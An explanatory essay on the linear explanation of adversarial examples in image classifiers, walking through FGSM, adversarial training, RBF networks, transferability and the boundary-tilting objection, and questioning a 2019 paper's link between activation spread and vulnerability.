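# The linear explanation of adversarial examples and the spread of activations inside neural networks

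## Adversarial examples, activations and the claim at issue

An adversarial example is an input to a machine learning model, usually an image, that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. The change can be too faint for a person to see. Researchers described the effect in image-recognising neural networks in 2013 and have since reduced it but not eliminated it.

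Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave one of the best-known explanations of adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that neural networks behave almost linearly, meaning that doubling a small change to the input roughly doubles its effect on the output, and that this is enough to produce adversarial examples when the input has many dimensions. In *On Geometric Structure of Activation Spaces in Neural Networks*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied how far apart a network places inputs of the same class at each layer. They found that these distances grow in deeper layers and, in a single sentence, linked this growth to adversarial examples, citing the 2014 paper. That paper doesn't report any such distances, so the link between the two findings needs separate evidence.

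### Layers and activation vectors

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers and outputs a label. The numbers are pixel brightnesses, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship, has 32 × 32 pixels per image with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Each photograph is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and "high-dimensional" just means that the space has many dimensions.

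A neural network passes these numbers through a chain of layers. Every layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones as they are. For a whole layer at once, the rule is

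hₖ = max(0, Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ), with h₀ = x,

where x is the input, Wₖ holds the weights of layer k and bₖ its constants.

A unit with two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and constant 0.5 turns inputs of 0.3 and 0.4 into 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7. Raising the first input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, and raising it by 0.2 raises the output by 0.4. The unit is exactly linear until the sum drops below zero, where the output stays at zero. A network of such units is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into many regions and the network's class scores are an exact linear function of the input within each one. A final softmax step converts these scores into probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest probability.

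An input's activation vector at a layer is the list of numbers the layer outputs for that input. A layer with 1,024 units gives a vector of 1,024 numbers, which is a point in a space. Jia and colleagues call the set of all such points the layer's activation space. The straight-line distance between two inputs' points at a layer is a same-class distance if the inputs belong to the same class, such as two photographs of cats, and a between-class distance if they belong to different classes, such as a photograph of a cat and one of a truck.

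### Which way to push, and how far

During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The loss is written J(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the weights and constants and y for the correct label. The procedure uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight changed a little.

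An attacker can instead leave the weights alone and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ. Each pixel value has one entry in this gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. The entry's sign shows whether brightening or darkening would raise the loss. The attacker can compute this gradient quickly with backpropagation, the same algorithm that computes gradients in training.

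How far an attacker can push the input depends on what counts as a small change. The perturbation η is the list of changes the attacker adds to the input, and the budget ε is the largest size η may have. That size can be measured by the max norm, ‖η‖∞ = max |ηᵢ|, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, or by the Euclidean norm, ‖η‖₂ = √(η₁² + … + ηₙ²), which is ordinary length.

The max norm and the Euclidean norm can disagree about which of two changes is larger. Suppose an attacker shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The max norm of this change is 0.031 and its Euclidean norm is 1.74. If the attacker instead takes one value from black to full brightness, both norms are 1. The first change is about thirty times smaller than the second by the max norm, but larger by the Euclidean norm.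 A max-norm budget lets the attacker alter every coordinate at once, so the Euclidean length of the change can grow with the number of coordinates even though no single value moves much. Goodfellow and colleagues preferred the max norm because images with 8 bits per pixel discard everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, and a classifier should not react to differences that the file format discards.

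A fixed budget also makes robustness measurable. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. No one can check every possible perturbation, so the figure is an upper limit that a better attack can lower. For example, one CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% under a standard set of attacks and 73.10% under a stronger one.

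### The discovery, and the first guess at a cause

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They had expected a network that recognises objects well to tolerate tiny changes to a picture, since such changes do not turn one object into another. To test this, they chose an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the perturbation with the smallest Euclidean norm that would make the network output l while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Because the exact problem is hard, they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss for the wrong label, and searching over the weight.

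The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, label a varied set of pictures as ostriches, although it had recognised the originals correctly. The average distortion was about 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two brightness steps out of 255. On MNIST, they reduced a small network's accuracy to zero with distortions of about 0.06. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size, since random noise about sixteen times stronger made the digits hard for a person to read but left the accuracy at 51%.

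Adversarial examples made for one network also caused errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. They then made adversarial examples for one network and enlarged the perturbations to 0.1. The other network misclassified 43% of these examples, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of equal strength. This is evidence against the idea that the errors are accidents of one training run.

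Szegedy and colleagues offered a tentative explanation. They described a network's output as "a highly nonlinear function of its input" and the mapping it learns as "fairly discontinuous". They suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability pockets that random sampling almost never hits, but that are scattered densely enough for one to lie close to nearly every ordinary image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. They added that they had no deep understanding of how often such pockets occur. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the suspected cause at the time was "extreme nonlinearity", perhaps made worse by too little regularisation (training constraints that discourage overfitting) and too little averaging over models.

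The 2013 results already contained evidence against this suspicion. Three of the six MNIST models in the main comparison were plain linear classifiers with no hidden layers, and the attack worked on them too. Fooling the most lightly regularised of the three took an average distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for the two networks with two hidden layers and 0.086 for the sixth model, whose single hidden layer came from an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its own input). A model with no nonlinearity before its final softmax was therefore about as easy to fool as the two deepest ones. Goodfellow and colleagues took this seriously and attributed adversarial examples to linearity instead.

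Image classifiers today are much more robust than those of 2013, though far from immune. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, the best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy falls from 93.68% on unaltered images to 73.71% under attacks with a max-norm budget of 8/255, while the accuracy of a network with ordinary training falls from 94.78% to zero. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

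### The sentence from 2019

Jia and colleagues were studying the shape of the cloud of points that each class forms inside a trained network, not attacks. As part of that work, they computed the distances between points of the same class at each layer of some small networks. They observed that these distances increase in deeper layers and wrote that "this is closely related to the existence of adversarial examples", citing Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They did not elaborate, indicate which part of the 2014 paper they had in mind, or report any attack on their own networks.

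It is hard to find a part of the 2014 paper that fits the claim. Its core argument compares an input with an altered copy of itself, not two different cats, and concerns how far the perturbation shifts a unit's weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues discuss distance between activation vectors once, when they note that computer vision researchers use it as a stand-in for how different two pictures look. They observe that adversarial examples undermine this practice, because an image and an altered copy that nobody can tell apart may correspond to completely different classes in the network's representation.

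Goodfellow and colleagues do describe growing activations in one other passage. They tried adversarial training, in which a network is trained on inputs perturbed to fool its current version. In some runs they perturbed the hidden layers instead of the image, and networks whose activations had no upper limit ended up with very large hidden activations. If anything, this counts against the 2019 claim, because the large activations made the added perturbation small by comparison.

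On a more charitable reading, every layer stretches distances, which moves two images of cats further apart and may also move an image of a cat further from its altered copy, so that a change too small to see at the input becomes large near the output. Szegedy and colleagues took a similar approach in 2013, when they calculated upper limits on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a distance, and their paper would have been the more natural one to cite. However, a layer that stretches all distances equally also moves cats further from trucks, so the altered cat must move further before the network mistakes it for a truck. The stretching would do harm only if it enlarged the perturbation more than it enlarged the separation between classes, and same-class distances alone cannot show whether it does.

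The claim therefore contains three questions, and each can have its own answer.

The linear explanation attributes adversarial vulnerability to near-linear behaviour in high dimensions, where many tiny changes, each pushing in a harmful direction, add up to a large change in a weighted sum. Salvatore and colleagues list several competing explanations, including networks' reliance on features that predict the label but do not survive small perturbations, the placement of the boundaries between classes, and the geometry of high-dimensional space itself. Their own explanation is that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class is far too large. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimate that natural photographs of a class extend in 10 to 20 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while this set extends in about 3,060, which leaves any image close to every class. Across 18 networks,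 the more robust ones tended to have lower-dimensional sets.

Whether same-class distances grow with depth is an empirical question, but the answer also depends on the measure chosen. Jia and colleagues themselves noted that, by a different measure, activation vectors of the same class tend to get closer together in deeper layers.

The remaining question is whether the growth in distance has anything to do with the vulnerability. Positive answers to the other two questions would not settle this, because a deep network can have both properties without either affecting the other. Evidence for a connection would require measuring spread and robustness in the same networks and finding that they vary together. It would be better still to change the spread during training and then test, with strong attacks, whether the network has become harder to fool.

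## The 2014 linear argument, step by step

### A single weighted sum

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a model that has no hidden layers and computes one weighted sum of its inputs. Write w for the list of its n weights and w·x for the sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. When an attacker adds a perturbation η to the input, the sum becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

The attacker's whole effect is the second term, w·η. Under a max-norm budget, each coordinate of η can take any value between −ε and ε, independently of the others. The product wᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, and it then equals ε|wᵢ|. Making this choice at every coordinate gives η = ε sign(w), where sign(w) lists the signs of the weights as +1 or −1. The sum rises by

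w·η = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn,

where ‖w‖₁ is the total size of the weights and m is their average size. An attacker who wants to lower the sum reverses every sign.

The budget ε stays the same however many inputs the model has, while the shift εmn grows in proportion to n. With enough inputs, individually negligible changes add up to a large change in the sum. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that w·x can grow with n too, in which case the shift is no larger relative to w·x.

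*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) describes GoogLeNet, an image classifier that takes colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 input values. Suppose a single unit reads all of them, and each of its weights is either 0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 0.007, the budget that Goodfellow and colleagues used on GoogLeNet, the best perturbation shifts the unit's sum by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the sum were the score of a two-class model, a shift from −5 to 5.5 would raise the probability of one class from 0.7% to 99.6%.

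If the attacker instead chooses the sign of each change by tossing a coin, the 150,528 contributions of ±0.00007 mostly cancel, and their sum typically has a size of about 0.00007 × √150,528, or 0.027. This is smaller than 10.5 by a factor of √n, here about 388. Both perturbations have a max norm of 0.007 and a Euclidean norm of about 2.7, so they differ only in direction. This is why a network can be robust to random noise and still fail against an attack of the same size.

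Later theory made this comparison more rigorous. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports that a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs tolerates random noise at least 15 times larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that for linear classifiers this ratio grows as the square root of the input dimension. The proof also covers attackers who must stay within a randomly chosen subspace. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times larger than the smallest unrestricted one, and a perturbation of that size may still be too faint to notice.

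Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography". Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture. A linear model responds most to whatever pattern lines up with its weights, even when the rest of the picture is far stronger.

When they wrote that the perturbation makes the "activation" grow, they meant only this weighted sum.

### From one unit to a deep network

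A deep network does not compute a single weighted sum, so the argument needs a further step. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately make networks behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. ReLU units are linear wherever they are active. A maxout unit, the kind used in most of their experiments, computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest, so it is linear as long as the same sum remains the largest. Even sigmoid units, whose S-shaped response flattens at both ends, are carefully tuned to work mostly in the nearly straight middle part. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that such networks are too linear to resist a perturbation designed for a linear model.

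To construct one, they replaced the loss with its linear approximation around the input:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y).

This has the same form as w·x + w·η, with the gradient in place of the weights. The same reasoning therefore gives the best perturbation:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

They named this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. If the approximation holds, the loss rises by ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁. FGSM computes one gradient per image, whereas the 2013 attack ran an optimisation search for each.

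In the paper's best-known demonstration, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues added an FGSM perturbation too faint to see, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The network labelled the perturbation alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the perturbation was not itself a hidden picture of a gibbon.

Goodfellow and colleagues regarded the success of an attack that takes so little computation as evidence for the linear explanation. The evidence is indirect, because a step along the gradient's signs can raise the loss enough to cause a mistake even if the loss curves considerably along the way. FGSM is the best attack within the budget only if the gradient at x predicts the loss across the whole budget. In the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues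 (2018) advise against FGSM for both attack and defence because the gradient often fails to predict the loss that far. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network.

### Logistic regression, where the attack is exact

For logistic regression, FGSM involves no approximation. The model separates two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and gives the class y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)). Its loss on an example is

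softplus(−y(w·x + b)), with softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z).

The quantity y(w·x + b) is the margin. It is positive when the model is right, and larger when the model is more confident. Softplus always rises with its argument, so the attacker raises the loss most by lowering the margin as far as possible. A perturbation changes the margin by y(w·η), and the lowest value this can take is −ε‖w‖₁, at η = −εy sign(w). The loss under the worst perturbation in the budget is therefore

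softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

Exact adversarial training minimises the average of this expression over the training examples. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for any norm. For example, if the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the Euclidean length of w replaces ‖w‖₁.

The formula printed in the 2014 paper is softplus(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which is correct only for y = 1. Goodfellow and colleagues took the sign of the gradient to be −sign(w), but it is −y sign(w). Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) noticed the missing label in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. For an example with y = −1, a margin of 3 and ε‖w‖₁ = 2, the ordinary loss is 0.049 and the worst-case loss is 0.313, but the printed formula gives 0.007, which is lower than the ordinary loss. The error does not affect the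 dot-product argument or FGSM, whose gradient takes the label into account.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the adversarial training loss with L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss to limit overfitting. In adversarial training, the same quantity is inside the softplus, so its influence fades once the model classifies an example with a large margin, whereas weight decay keeps penalising the weights. In a classifier with many outputs, weight decay also overestimates what an attacker can do, because usually no single η aligns with the weights of every class. In their experiments, a maxout network trained well on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25. L1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the training error above 5%, and smaller coefficients gave no benefit.

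Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on logistic regression by training a model to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25. The perturbation was the sign pattern of the weights, and to a person it looked nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

Galloway and colleagues repeated this test with L2 weight decay, which penalises the Euclidean length of w, and with starting weights equal to the average 3 minus the average 7. The error under the same attack fell to 59%, while the error on ordinary digits rose to 4%. They concluded that linearity does not by itself make a model this vulnerable. Their result is compatible with the formula, in which vulnerability depends on the size of ε‖w‖₁ relative to the margin. Pixels near the border of an MNIST image are almost always black, so a weight there adds almost nothing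 to the margin on real digits but adds its full ε|wᵢ| to the attack. The 2014 model had many such weights. The dot-product argument gives the size of the shift for a given set of weights, but it does not explain why training produces weights whose margin is so small relative to that shift.

Galloway and colleagues also disputed the claim that the penalty in adversarial training fades by itself, finding that it did not with ε = 0.25 on the same task. Their FGSM-trained model classified about 96% of ordinary digits and 71% of FGSM examples correctly, but an attacker could reduce its accuracy to chance by altering a few well-chosen pixels, with no limit on how much each one changed.

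### What the attack did to larger models

Most of the 2014 experiments used MNIST with ε = 0.25, a visible change equal to a quarter of the full brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this size by noting that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. The table gives the error rates of their ten-digit classifiers on FGSM examples and, where reported, the average probability each model assigned to its wrong answers.

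| Model | Error under FGSM | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layers | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network trained with noise of ±ε on each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout network trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | 91.1% | – |
| MP-DBM, a generative model | 97.5% | – |
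| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Maxout network after adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.1, with an average confidence of 96.6%. Preprocessing had rescaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so this ε is not comparable with one measured on raw pixel values.

Random guessing among ten classes would produce an error rate of 90%. The attack did more than reduce the maxout network to guessing, because a guessing model would not have 97.6% confidence in its answers. The softmax classifier, the only purely linear model in the table, did worse than guessing. This fits the linear explanation, because FGSM is closest to exact on a linear model.

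Several rows test other explanations, including the idea that adversarial examples come from quirks of individual networks, which averaging would remove. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. The error was 91.1% when they attacked the whole ensemble and still 87.9% when they computed the attack from a single member. Averaging can only remove errors that differ between networks, so these networks evidently had most of their errors in common.

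Another idea was that unnatural inputs would not fool a generative model, which learns what digits look like and not just how to tell them apart. The MP-DBM is such a model, and the attack raised its error rate from 0.88% on ordinary digits to 97.5%. Generative training is therefore not enough in general, though some other form of it might help.

Goodfellow and colleagues also examined linearity directly in one experiment. They moved an image of a 4 steadily along its FGSM direction and recorded each class's score before the softmax step. The scores changed in long straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This contradicts the 2013 picture of adversarial examples as isolated pockets, at least along this line. However, the experiment covered only one digit in one network, and later researchers have tested the same property much more thoroughly.

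### Training on the attack

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues had tried mixing adversarial examples into the training data, but generating them was too slow for extensive experiments. With FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new ones at every training step, always aimed at the network's current weights. They minimised

αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

with α = 0.5, so that the original and the altered image counted equally. They expected this to help deep networks more than linear models. A linear model can't give a constant output around each training image and different outputs for different images, whereas a network with a large enough hidden layer can approximate such a function. Ordinary training gives it no reason to.

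The first benefit of adversarial training was better accuracy on ordinary digits. The baseline was the network from *Maxout Networks* (2013), which had two maxout layers and an error rate of 0.94%. Adversarial training lowered this to 0.84%. Since the network still made errors on adversarial versions of its training images, Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged its layers from 240 units to 1,600 and used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. The average error rate over five runs was then 0.782%. Without adversarial training, the enlarged network overfitted and had an error rate of 1.14%.

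Adversarial training also cut the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's confidence in its mistakes still averaged 81.4%. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made for the original network, and the original misclassified 40.9% of those made for the adversarially trained one.

Training with random noise of the same maximum size, as a control, gave almost no protection (see the table). This is because the expected value of the dot product w·η is zero when η is random noise with mean zero, so a noisy image is often no harder to classify than the original, and sometimes easier. Adversarial training instead uses the few points in the same box around the image that are hardest to classify.

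The 17.9% figure measures resistance to the attack the network had trained on, and stronger attacks have since changed how researchers interpret such numbers. The standard stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small FGSM steps, recomputing the gradient after each and moving the image back inside the budget whenever it leaves. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) reports an adversarially trained MNIST network that was 94.9% accurate on FGSM examples but only 6.1% accurate on PGD examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no robustness to PGD. They trained on PGD examples instead, and their MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest direct attack they tried at ε = 0.3.

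This failure can happen suddenly. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and watched its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fall from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data. The network continued to resist FGSM throughout. If its loss had been linear within the budget, FGSM would have found the worst perturbation, so a network that resisted FGSM would also have resisted PGD.

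The one-step training used in 2014 does produce some real robustness when it does not collapse. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods, kept the best version from each run, and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Plain FGSM training reached 37.3% accuracy. PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5%, and the best refinements of the one-step method reached about 50% in less than half the training time. The 2014 results do not show how much of the drop in error to 17.9% came from real robustness.

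### A model that is not linear

If linearity causes adversarial examples, a model that is far from linear should be less vulnerable to them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a radial basis function (RBF) network. Each of its units measures the input's distance from a central point μ, rather than computing a weighted sum, and its output falls away from μ in every direction like a bell curve. An input far from all the centres gets a low probability for every class.

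FGSM with ε = 0.25 still caused the RBF network to misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its confidence averaged only 1.2% on those mistakes, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. A user who ignored low-confidence answers would have avoided nearly all of the harm. Goodfellow and colleagues also fed the models random noise and, because noise is not a digit, counted any answer with more than 50% confidence as an error. The maxout network had an error rate of 98.35%, the softmax classifier 59.8% and the RBF network zero. A linear score grows without limit as the input moves further in the direction of the weights, even far from any training data.

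The RBF network was a poor classifier, because it could not recognise a digit that had moved far from its centres. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep networks with units of this kind, but every version nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error even on the training set. They concluded that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb".

The comparison between RBF and maxout networks is among the paper's better evidence because it varies linearity, the supposed cause. But the two networks differ in much more than linearity, and FGSM is a weak attack on a strongly curved function, where the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the function further away. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) supports the second concern. Its networks use units that, like RBF units, respond only to a limited range of inputs. They could reject FGSM examples on MNIST but failed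 to defend against PGD.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Szegedy and colleagues had found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. The 2013 picture of scattered pockets doesn't easily explain this, because two networks would need pockets in the same places. Goodfellow and colleagues explained it by the direction of the perturbation. A perturbation raises a linear score whenever its dot product with the weights is positive, so adversarial examples fill broad regions, and a perturbation made for one model will work on any other with similar weights. They proposed that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data.

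To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave the ones that fooled it to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. The softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Much of this gap arose because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. When each classifier was compared only on the examples it also got wrong, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

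The gap of 30 points is in the direction that the hypothesis predicts. The RBF network's 54.3% agreement with the maxout network is harder to interpret, because two models choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would agree only about 11% of the time. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a sign that the RBF network has a strong linear component. The agreement may simply arise because some digits resemble each other, so that any reasonable model will tend to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9. In that case, part of the 84.6% would also be unrelated to linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the common mistakes.

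### What the paper says about hidden layers

Szegedy and colleagues had found that perturbing the hidden layers of a sigmoid network during training reduced overfitting more than perturbing the image. Goodfellow and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing the image, because networks with unbounded units learned larger activations, which reduced the effect of perturbing the hidden layers.

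The escape works through scale. Suppose that training adds a perturbation η of fixed size to the activation vector h, and that the next layer computes v·h. If the network multiplies h by 100 and divides v by 100, the next layer computes

(v/100)·(100h + η) = v·h + (v·η)/100.

The output without the perturbation is the same as before, and the effect of the perturbation is a hundred times smaller. ReLU and maxout units allow this rescaling exactly, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by 100 multiplies its output by 100. The rescaling doesn't protect the network against an attacker who perturbs the image, because the change that reaches the hidden layer grows by the same factor. It also multiplies every distance between activation vectors at that layer by 100 without changing any labels. The distance between two activation vectors from the same class can therefore become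 very large for reasons unrelated to adversarial examples.

Goodfellow and colleagues found two ways around the problem. In a model whose units saturate (their outputs level off), perturbing the hidden layers worked about as well as perturbing the input. They also tried rotating the activation vector by a small angle instead of adding a perturbation to it. A rotation moves a long vector further than a short one, so larger activations don't reduce its effect. Maxout networks trained successfully this way, but ordinary accuracy improved much less than it did from perturbing the image. Their best results with hidden perturbations never came from perturbing the last hidden layer. Only a linear step and a softmax or sigmoid follow that layer, and these can't represent a function that stays constant around each point, so training with perturbations there tended to underfit.

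Goodfellow and colleagues called the distance between activation vectors a "clearly flawed" guide to how alike two pictures look, but they measured no distances to support this. Two activation vectors can lie close together on opposite sides of a class boundary, so a change of label does not imply a large distance. A confident mistake involves a large change in the final scores, which are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations. Those activations must therefore change, and by a sizeable amount unless the weights are large.

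## Whether higher input dimension makes classifiers more vulnerable

### The ratio objection

In the 2014 argument, the shift εmn grows with the number of inputs, n, but it changes a label only if it is large compared with the unaltered image's score, w·x. Tanay and Griffin pointed out that this score is also a sum of n terms. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution of values as the image grows, the score also grows in proportion to n. The ratio of the shift to the score then stays constant, and larger images would be no easier to attack.

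Tanay and Griffin tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s, both at the original 28 × 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 × 200 by interpolation, which gives each new pixel a value between those of its neighbours. At each size they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary and leaves as wide a gap as it can, and both models had an error rate of 2.7%. They then moved the test digits straight towards the boundary until the model misclassified 99% of them. This took a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was almost the same, 0.164 and 0.155, although the large images have 51 times as many inputs.

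Tanay and Griffin also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In each 100 × 100 pixel image, the left half is random noise, and the right half is solid black in one class and solid white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class gave the left half weights near zero and the right half nearly equal weights, and it classified new images perfectly. An attacker has to raise all 5,000 pixels on the right to mid-grey to bring a black-sided image to the boundary, a change with a Euclidean norm of 35. A person would also see the result as halfway between the classes. They admit that the problem is very artificial, but it has 10,000 inputs and a linear classifier, so it refutes the 2014 conclusion that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples.

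### When the ratio grows and when it does not

Which side is right depends on how the weights relate to the data. We can see this by measuring each pixel relative to its average over both classes, so that the scores centre on zero.

Suppose each weight is positive where one class is brighter and negative where the other is, so that every pixel moves the score towards the correct class. If a class's average brightness at a pixel typically differs from the overall average by a, the natural score is about amn. The attacker shifts it by εmn. The ratio of the shift to the natural score is ε/a, which doesn't depend on the number of inputs, as Tanay and Griffin argued. In the solid half of their noise images, a is 0.5, so the attacker needs ε = 0.5 at any image size.

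Now suppose that the signs of the weights are unrelated to the data. The pixels' contributions to the natural score mostly cancel, leaving a score of about sm√n, where s is the typical deviation of a pixel from its average. The attacker's changes still all add up, so the shift is still εmn. The ratio of the shift to the score is now (ε/s)√n, which grows with the size of the image. The attacker can reverse a typical score when this ratio is above 1. With s = 0.25 and ε = 0.007, it is 0.8 for an MNIST image, 1.6 for a CIFAR-10 image and 11 for GoogLeNet's 150,528 inputs.

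A classifier with only unrelated weights would be useless, but a working one can contain many of them. Where the pixels vary a lot, an unrelated weight adds noise to the score, so training tends to shrink it. Where they hardly vary, as at the border of an MNIST image, the weight has little effect on the scores of real images, so training does little to remove it. The 2014 argument therefore works if a classifier has many of these low-effect weights, and otherwise the objection does.

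The MNIST test that supported the objection was of the second sort. Interpolation makes neighbouring pixels nearly identical, and Tanay and Griffin regularised the classifier enough to keep its weights close to the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. They noted that less regularisation would have given a lower error rate.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation depends on directions in which the data hardly vary. Digits and photographs occupy a small part of the space of all possible images. A boundary has to separate the classes only in that part, so elsewhere it can tilt at almost any angle without affecting accuracy. If it tilts far enough, it passes close to every image, and an attacker can cross it with a small step in a direction in which real images hardly vary.

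They measured how far the boundary leans relative to that of the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its weight vector points from one class average to the other. The deviation angle δ is the angle between this vector and the weight vector of the classifier under study. If the averages are a distance D apart and the boundary passes midway between them, each average lies (D/2)cos δ from the boundary. This distance is D/2 when δ is zero and shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 90°.

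Tilting the boundary a lot can leave almost every label unchanged. Tanay and Griffin considered bell-shaped data whose variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in another. Tilting the boundary along the low-variance direction from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. If those are also the deviation angles, the same tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to the class averages.

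Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on the original MNIST 3s and 7s at seven strengths of regularisation. The deviation angle was about 4° at the strongest and 83° at the weakest, and the test error was lowest in between. With strong regularisation, the perturbation was large and looked like an average 3 minus an average 7, which contradicts the 2014 remark that such a pattern has no recognisable connection with the two digits. With weak regularisation, it was a faint speckle, much like the one that fooled GoogLeNet. They inferred that the strongest adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting, and guessed that the same holds for deep networks.

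One of their results does not fit well with the overfitting part of their explanation. When they rescaled the pixels before training and tuned the regularisation for accuracy, the test error fell to 1.2%, yet the deviation angle was 86°. So a steeply tilted boundary can classify new digits very well, and test accuracy does not reveal the tilt.

For neural networks, the best theoretical support comes from *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023), which studies networks with one hidden layer and training data that lie exactly in a flat subspace of the d-dimensional input space. Each training step changes a unit's weights by some combination of the training inputs, so the part of the weights at right angles to the subspace keeps its random starting values. This part consists of idle weights, which contribute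 exactly nothing to the score of any real input.

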